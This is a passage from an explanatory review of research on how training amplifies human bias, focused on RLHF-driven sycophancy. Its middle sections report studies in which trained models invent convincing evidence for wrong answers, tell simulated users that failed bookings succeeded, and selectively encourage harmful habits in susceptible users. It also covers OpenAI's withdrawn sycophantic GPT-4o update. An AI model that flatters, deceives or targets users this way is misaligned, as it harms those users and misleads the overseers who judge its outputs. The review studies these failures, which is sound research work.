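In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each array was, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 images running from fully sad to fully happy, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people called 53.08% of them "more sad." The bias was strongest at the start (56.72% in the first block of trials) and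 then mostly wore off.

The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sadder. It labeled 65.33% of them "more sad." The tilt, which here and in the table means the percentage points above 50% that went to "more sad," had grown from 3 to 15. To find out why, the researchers trained the network again on other sets of labels.

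| Labels used in training | Correct labels | Tilt in labels | Network's accuracy | Network's tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The last three sets of labels had the same bias, but the network enlarged it only when the labels were noisy. After training on random labels, it classified every array as "more sad."

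Always answering "sad" is the best strategy for matching these labels, because they are random and nothing in the picture helps to predict them. It matches 53% of the labels, while answering "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. Training for accuracy therefore favors giving the more common answer every time.

A network of this kind usually computes a probability and then gives the more likely answer. If its probabilities were calibrated, meaning they matched the real frequencies, it would assign "sad" a probability of 53% for every array. Those probabilities would preserve the original bias exactly, and the bias grows only when the network converts them into answers and says "sad" every time.

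People's answers were noisy but not random, so the network's bias fell in between. The network was slightly more accurate than the people who trained it, even though it was much more biased. The figures in the table imply that people said "sad" for about 66% of the sadder arrays and 40% of the happier ones, while the network did so for about 81% and 49%. The network was therefore better than people at recognizing the sadder arrays but worse at recognizing the happier ones.

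### How much of this is unavoidable

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a simple example of the same problem. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of women who work in health care, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. The most accurate classifier labels all of them nurses and is right 67% of the time. A model that assigned the labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share of nurses at two-thirds but be right only 56% of the time.

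Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the most accurate classifier goes when the pictures do contain some information. They assume two groups whose features follow bell curves. Let p be the larger group's share and D the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The classifier then assigns this share of cases to the larger group:

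1 − (1 − p)Φ(b + D/2) − pΦ(b − D/2), where b = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the larger group makes up 75% of cases and the averages are half a standard deviation apart, the classifier puts about 99% of cases in the larger group, and any correction would make it less accurate.

This formula probably doesn't explain all of the bias in the face experiment. The network matched 69% of people's answers on new arrays. With p = 0.53 and D = 1, the ideal classifier is also right 69% of the time, but it puts only about 55% of cases in the larger group, not 65%. Face arrays may not fit the formula's assumptions, or the network may have had too little data. Leino and colleagues found that ordinary training gives weak clues too much weight when examples are scarce, which can create a bias even when both groups are the same size. This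 part of the bias shrinks with more data, and removing it need not reduce accuracy.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) also found that the strength of bias amplification is related to the amount of training data and to the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence.

The bias can grow further if a model's labels become training data for the next model. Taori and Hashimoto trained a model to label activities and people in photographs, and looked at activities for which about 70% of the people were labeled female. The first model labeled 90% of them female. They then retrained it repeatedly, adding new pictures to the dataset each time, 80% of which the model had labeled. After 16 rounds, it labeled 97% of them female.

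They proved a limit on this process. If each round adds m human labels and k machine labels, and a newly trained model never exceeds the bias in its data by more than δ, the total increase is at most δ(m + k)/m. With 80% machine labels, that is 5δ. An initial error of 1 point could therefore grow to 5 at most, but for the photographs the initial error was 20 points, which made the limit 100 points and therefore uninformative. In another test, where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. Some classifiers behave much like the model that assigns labels in proportion, though nobody designed them to.

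### What the network did to people

Glickman and Sharot also tested whether the network's bias would spread back to people. Another 50 people first judged arrays alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad." They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers to these arrays were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, and 61.4% of the time by the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying individual answers.

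The same procedure without a network had no such effect. In that version, 50 people studied earlier participants' answers and then judged new arrays. They called 54.8% of the new arrays "more sad," which wasn't reliably different from the original 53%. When another group saw those people's answers, its rate hardly changed (50.6% before and 51.5% during).

People who saw the network's biased answers became more biased, and the effect was larger when they believed the answers came from a machine than when they thought they came from another person.

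Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 percentage points raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. In the other task, people saw pictures of financial managers that the image generator Stable Diffusion had made, 85% of which showed White men. Afterward, they picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

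So a machine can make people more accurate as well as more biased. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* similarly found that simulated AI advice could strengthen people's stereotyped choices or reverse them, depending on whether the advice agreed with the stereotype or went against it.

It's less clear how much of this happens outside experiments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared errors in human and AI forecasts across categories of question. The correlation between the two error patterns fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after the release of ChatGPT, whereas one might expect it to rise if people were adopting AI errors. The questions may have changed too, so the fall doesn't show that AI had no influence.

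### From a verdict to a score

The face network was a classifier, not a value learner. It labeled the arrays researchers gave it and didn't design new ones that people would call sad.

A reward model doesn't have to enlarge a bias in the way the face network did, because it gives a score instead of a decision. Suppose that 62% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them. With β = 1, the standard model of choice converts this into a gap of 0.5 points between the two answers' scores. The same formula converts a gap of 0.5 back into 62%, so the reward model preserves the bias at its original size. The bias grows when developers train a language model to score highly.

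Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this step. They start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − (1/t) KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward for answers y to a prompt x. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from π_base, the model as it was before this training. At a low optimization strength t, the penalty keeps the model close to π_base. Raising t weakens the penalty, so training moves the model further from π_base to increase the reward.

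The best policy has an exact form:

π_t(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(t·r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 40% of the original model's answers agree with it. All the agreeing answers score 0.5 and all the corrections score 0. The odds of agreement after training are then

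(0.4/0.6) × e^(0.5t)

The table also shows what happens if raters prefer corrections by the same margin.

| Optimization strength | Agreement if it scores 0.5 higher | Agreement if it scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 40% | 40% |
| t = 1 | 52% | 29% |
| t = 2 | 64% | 20% |
| t = 4 | 83% | 8% |

The raters' preference for agreement stays at 62% throughout the middle column, but the model's rate of agreement keeps rising toward 100%. In the right-hand column, the same training nearly eliminates the error. Stronger optimization amplifies any preference in the reward, including a preference for the truth.

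A weaker bias can still have a substantial effect. If raters preferred agreement only 56% of the time, about the highest rate for any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, agreement would rise from 40% to 64% at t = 4.

Training could instead aim to reproduce the raters' proportions. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that maximizing reward with no restraint makes a model give only the majority's preferred answer. It proposes a different restraint, called preference matching, which would make the model give each answer as often as raters prefer it. In the example, the model would agree 62% of the time, however often it agreed before training. Preference matching resembles the use of calibrated probabilities in a classifier. It stops the bias from growing but doesn't remove it, and it is meant for questions with no single correct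 answer.

### When training increases an error

Real answers don't all have one of two scores, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be any measure of bad behavior, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(t·r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the original model's answers. If bad answers tend to have larger values of e^(t·r), the covariance is positive and training makes bad behavior more common. In the example at t = 1, e^(t·r) is 1.649 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.649, or 0.156, and Z is 1.259. Dividing the covariance by Z gives an increase of 0.124, which takes agreement from 40% to 52%.

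The product 0.4 × 0.6 means that the effect of training also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed 1% of the time, training at t = 1 would have raised this to only 1.6%. If it had never agreed, training could not have made it start, just as training can't reinforce fins that a system never draws.

When optimization is weak, only the average rewards matter. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and falls if they score lower. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

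Under stronger optimization, a few unusual answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 is so persuasive that it scores 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.05, and weak training reduces agreement from 40% to 31% at t = 0.5. Agreement rises again to 38% at t = 1 and reaches 95% at t = 2, nearly all of it from the persuasive answers, which correspond to the doctored ruler in the line example. A developer who checked the average scores, or tested the model only after light training, would have expected an improvement.

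### From raters to rewards

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Comparing two agreeing answers, or two corrections, reveals little about whether raters favor agreement. The informative comparisons are mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind. For each mixed pair, take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds:

ln(P / (1 − P))

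The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average over all mixed pairs. If P is always 62%, the statistic is 0.5. It equals the mean reward gap when the standard model of choice describes the raters correctly and there are enough comparisons.

The statistic can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 63% of mixed pairs, but the statistic is about −0.16 because the bad answers lose almost every time.

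Very weak training would slightly reduce agreement in this case. But training quickly removes the terrible answers, and the remaining agreeing answers score higher than corrections, so agreement would rise from 40% at the start to 58% at t = 1. The statistic therefore predicts the direction of the first small step better than it predicts the final result.

Raters' choices may also not fit the standard model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the statistic is positive but the learned reward favors corrections. They prove this can't happen if the statistic is large enough compared with the model's average error. For example, if all probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 20% and 80%, a statistic of 0.5 guarantees a reward that favors agreement as long as the average error is below 8 percentage points.

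The analysis is the same whether raters favor agreement out of kindness or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are judging corrections of their own beliefs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that comparing raters with one another, a common quality check, may miss a bias that comes from shared working conditions.

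### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap with three public reward models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. With each reward model, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

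So corrections scored higher for most prompts, and stronger optimization should usually help there. The prompts on which it does harm are still common.

The exact share is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. Answers written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident, and the researchers didn't control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also contained no factual error, such as one that asked for the model's favorite color and suggested blue.

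They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes the answers. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the winners. But the researchers had measured the gap on answers that other models wrote under special instructions. The test shows that the gap also predicts what happens to answers that a model writes without those instructions.

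Best-of-N can enlarge a bias very quickly because it uses only the order of the scores. If 40% of a model's answers agree and every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, the best of four answers agrees with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Shrinking the gap in scores from 0.5 points to 0.01 wouldn't change this. In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the effect is weaker.

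The researchers also compared two versions of an open-source model and found that the version trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the earlier one. They hadn't trained either version, so the comparison is weaker evidence that a reward gap caused the difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models with an AI judge in place of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that emphasized the value and another copy with a judge that emphasized its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group of copies inappropriately agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often on average than the second group. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.88% versus 36.93%), and the first copy agreed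 inappropriately more often than the second for all 20 values.

The growth over time matches the theory's prediction, but the effect is modest even for values picked to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also can't show how strongly human raters' biases would grow.

### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original model did, they look for the one closest to the ordinary result of RLHF. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. For a given prompt, the penalty is

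λ = (1/t) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(t·r) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. In the main example, λ is 0.5 at any t. The penalty cancels the gap, so agreement stays at 40%.

In the example with rare persuasive answers, the right penalty depends on how hard developers optimize. It is zero at t = 1, where training slightly reduces agreement even without a penalty, and about 1.7 at t = 2. A penalty that was adequate for a lightly trained model could be too small for a more heavily trained one.

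The correction is minimal in that it leaves relative scores unchanged among agreeing answers and among answers that correct the user. Within each group, a good explanation still scores higher than a bad one. But the correction doesn't make the model any more truthful than it was before RLHF, so the original 40% remains.

Penalizing agreement with false beliefs also requires someone to know which beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. Developers would also need a program that detects agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, a model might learn to endorse a belief by choosing facts selectively, without stating that it agrees.

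Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single penalty that prevents agreement from rising on average. Agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others. They didn't test either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

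The main theory is also idealized. It assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them as well as possible, and training that finds the exact best policy. Real training meets none of these assumptions, and the resulting errors could strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Why cleaner data can help or hurt

A classifier and an optimized language model can both enlarge the same bias, but they respond differently to better data. The face network enlarged the 3-point bias because it had to guess, and it stopped doing so when 97% of the labels were correct.

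Making raters more reliable can strengthen a bias under RLHF, because reducing the noise in their choices makes a systematic error easier to optimize. Suppose raters actually like agreement, and better working conditions double their rationality parameter β. They now prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time instead of 62%, so a reward model fitted with β = 1 learns a gap of 1 point instead of 0.5. At t = 4, the trained model agrees with the false belief 97% of the time, up from 83%.

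Calibration also helps only in the first case. A developer can preserve the 53% in the face experiment by using calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers. In the worked example, agreement rose to 83% even though the reward model was already perfectly calibrated. Preventing that increase takes weaker optimization, a different reward or different comparisons.

A classifier's exaggeration of a majority also has a limit, which it reaches when it gives the majority's answer every time. But an optimized model can come to favor a kind of answer that raters usually reject, as it did when one agreeing answer in 100 scored 5.

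Both processes may affect large language models, which first learn to predict text and many of which then train on human preferences. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that studies typically find stronger biases in these models' output than in the people who produced their training data. For example, *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that GPT-4o and other models relied on faces more heavily than people do when judging competence. They also did so when giving ratings on a nine-point scale, so the forced choice between two faces probably doesn't fully explain the result. But comparing finished models with people can't show whether prediction or later optimization enlarged the bias. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same bias before and after each stage of training.

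## Whether trained and deployed systems learn to exploit human error

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to make a before-and-after comparison of this kind. They reported that RLHF made models' wrong answers more convincing without making the models correct more often. Another group has since found serious faults in how they trained the models.

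### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known right answers so they could measure judged quality and actual quality separately. In the reading task, QuALITY, a model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), picks one of two answers, and argues for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it writes programs that each have to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

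The researchers trained small models, of about 7 billion parameters, with three different rewards:

- For reading, they used a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions.
- In a separate run on the same task, they used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and the researchers wanted a reward that resembled this kind of checking.

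Human evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The main measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as right. The researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

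| Task and reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Actual correctness barely changed. The often-quoted increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS come from the top and bottom rows and are in percentage points. With the task-specific reward, judges gave the wrong verdict 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

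The judges' comments help explain why. Before RLHF, models often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, they invented evidence that fit their argument. The programs they wrote also became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests a judge wrote for it and left the judge 100% confident, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

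Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more right answers, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the experiment's code and reran part of it. They found that in the reading task the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of each story during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified roughly 86 to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question.

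The language model usually couldn't produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it anyway, so almost the only way to get a higher score was to argue more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, their trained models answered with a single letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering instead of afterward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original version's accuracy had stayed at around 50%.

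The missing text may not be the whole explanation. Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or its prompts had contributed to the original result. The researchers didn't test which.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues said they had made the reward models flawed on purpose but had not intended the deception. They never prompted a model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

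The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. The judges in the human study had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model was not given it. The model therefore had less information than the people it stood in for, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in a well-run training pipeline.

The human measurements still hold despite the critique. Human judges accepted more of these models' wrong outputs after training, although the reward came from an automatic substitute for human judgment. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how people would judge the repaired model. That model still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and those wrong answers, though fewer, might be more convincing.

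The programming result is more reliable. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

Missing information explains these errors better than an illusion does. A judge who saw a program fail most of the 34 tests would stop believing that it worked, whereas one line in the Müller-Lyer figure still looks longer even after someone has measured both. The experiment resembles the case Lang and colleagues analyzed, in which judges are partly informed and training favors work that looks better than it is.

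### Feedback from the person in the conversation

The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped lead an experiment on this incentive, using feedback from users rather than annotators. User feedback is free for a company to collect, and it may reflect customers' preferences more accurately than annotators' ratings do. But users rate answers about their own lives, and the model can often infer something about who they are.

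Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on approval from simulated users. In each round the model held conversations, another language model rated them as a user might, and training made highly rated replies more likely. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

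| Situation | What the model learned to do | Why approval was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | The user wants validation now |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Say that it succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip | The user lacks information |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the bad consequences | The rating comes before the harm |
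| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | The user likes agreement |

The booking case is like the hidden installation error in Lang and colleagues' example: a user who saw the failed booking would withdraw their approval. In the harmful habit case, the user may know all the relevant facts and still prefer encouragement at that moment. More information might not change their rating of the conversation, though they might rate it differently a month later.

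All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what these users would reward. The experiment therefore shows how training responds to exploitable feedback, but not how much of it real people give. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of susceptible users is enough for a model to learn this behavior. When they repeated the harmful-habit conversations with only 2% of users susceptible, the model learned to encourage the habits of those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The susceptible users' background information included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when the hints were different.

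A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the training favors this. Suppose 98% of users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 80.2% |

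If the model can't tell the groups apart, good advice scores much higher. If it can, it gains another 1.2 points by harming the minority. A company tracking average satisfaction would see a slight improvement.

Annotator feedback and user feedback should be treated separately, mainly because a model can also exploit an individual's weaknesses when it learns from users. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only errors that are common among annotators. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who hold their own conversations with the model, because their messages contain clues about them.

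Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected nothing wrong. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently than it had before training. When made to write out their reasoning, models almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some situations, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage the user from traveling.

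### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals shape each update, measuring qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

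A signal doesn't have to dominate to have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 points above agreement with a false belief, while user ratings score agreement 1 point above corrections. If user ratings get 10% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.35 points overall. If they get 40%, agreement leads by 0.10. For a model that starts out agreeing 40% of the time, training at optimization strength t = 4 would bring agreement down to 14% in the first case and up to 50% in the second. (OpenAI hasn't given its actual weights, so these are only for illustration.)

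OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. A test that relies on approval can't reliably catch a model that has become too good at winning approval, just as more feedback from the same camera angle didn't expose the robot hand.

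This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product. OpenAI reported in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But the evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence that it happened. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reported no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

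In its earlier statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback," which suggests that the feedback reflected users' short-term wants. Some users may also have been mistaken, since a thumbs-up can come from someone who believes their bad business plan is brilliant or from someone who just enjoys the compliment.

According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a later training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

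### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models are still sycophantic, but they don't seem to be getting steadily worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. In each request, the user said which way they were leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

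One-sided arguments can still lead to a good decision, so this measure doesn't show how often models endorse something false. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested that with GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The model answered questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong or alternative answer. By the end, 59.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 81.9% when it was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. On neutral exam questions, the instructions made almost no difference (54.3% without and 53.0% with). So the model could have given many more correct answers under pressure than it did without the instructions.

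Figures like these may not exactly match what people see in an app, because most benchmarks send questions through a programming interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four models with the same prompts through that interface and through their chat apps, and found different levels of sycophancy.

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard. Each person talked to one of four versions of the model: the ordinary one, the one with accuracy instructions, or either of two instructed to be sycophantic. On five-point scales, people gave the accuracy version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also rated the accuracy version less respectful than any of the others.

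These results don't show that people preferred false answers, because the policy questions had no agreed right answer and the researchers measured accuracy in a different task. The instructions may have made the accuracy version colder as well as less agreeable. Still, a company that chose between the two versions by satisfaction alone would have picked the one that gives in to pressure more often. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's help, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

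### Whether flattery changes decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment had more hopeful results. Each of its 1,500 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, and others decided alone. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it.

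The AI reduced the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. If people took such advice at face value, the gap should have widened, as 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed expected. People also became somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer.

This is probably because the AI gave people useful information, including some arguments against their leaning, and because people discounted its flattery, though not completely. When the researchers told the AI to be more sycophantic, the gap was no longer reliably smaller than without any AI. People who used AI less than once a week also benefited less from the ordinary version, perhaps because they were less familiar with how it responds.

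The comparison was with having no AI, so the ordinary version could have done some harm and still helped overall. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Cheng and colleagues that instead compared two AIs. People who talked to an AI instructed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair a personal conflict than people who talked to one instructed not to be. The two findings are compatible, because sycophantic advice can be worse than candid advice but better than none.

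Participants found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and the two sycophantic versions. The earlier calculations assumed that agreement always scores higher, in which case stronger optimization keeps increasing it. If approval instead levels off or falls once a model becomes too flattering, optimizing average approval should stop increasing flattery near that point. But a minority of users may still reward extreme agreement, and a model that recognizes them could flatter them more.

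### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have optimized for users' reactions for much longer than chatbot companies. Their ranking systems are value learners in a simple sense, because they predict which posts a person will like, share, reply to or linger over, and show more of those.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's algorithm gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

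| What users reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see political tweets like this one | −0.18 |

The algorithm did slightly better than the newest-first list at showing people tweets they wanted, so engagement contains some information about preferences. For political tweets it did worse, and the ones it chose were much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The audit covers a single moment for each user and can't show whether the effects last.

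The explanation here is probably a conflict between a momentary reaction and a considered preference, rather than an illusion. Someone who stops to read a furious tweet usually sees correctly that it is furious, but on reflection would rather not have given it their attention. However, people's survey answers about what they prefer can also be wrong.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted and kept the top ten. This list contained less anger and hostility. Hostility fell mainly because the list had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People asked for fewer tweets from their opponents, so a system that follows stated preferences could show them less disagreement.

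A newer audit suggests that part of the problem is how the ranking system interprets behavior. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the fall of 2024. They compared each person's stated values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The correlation averaged 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but was −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

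People's likes and reposts fit their stated values fairly well, but their replies fit much less well. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this directly, and they had few replies to study. If they are right, someone who writes an angry reply may have understood the post and acted as they meant to, and the error is in using replies as a sign of what people want to see.

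## Attempts to correct the error, and how they were tested

If X's ranking system wrongly counts angry replies as interest, a better model of why people reply should help it predict what they want to see. Researchers have tried writing such models by hand and learning them from data. Others have given suspect judgments less weight, or changed the conditions under which people judge. With each approach, someone must still decide what counts as a mistake, because behavior alone isn't enough to determine that.

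### Writing a known bias into the model

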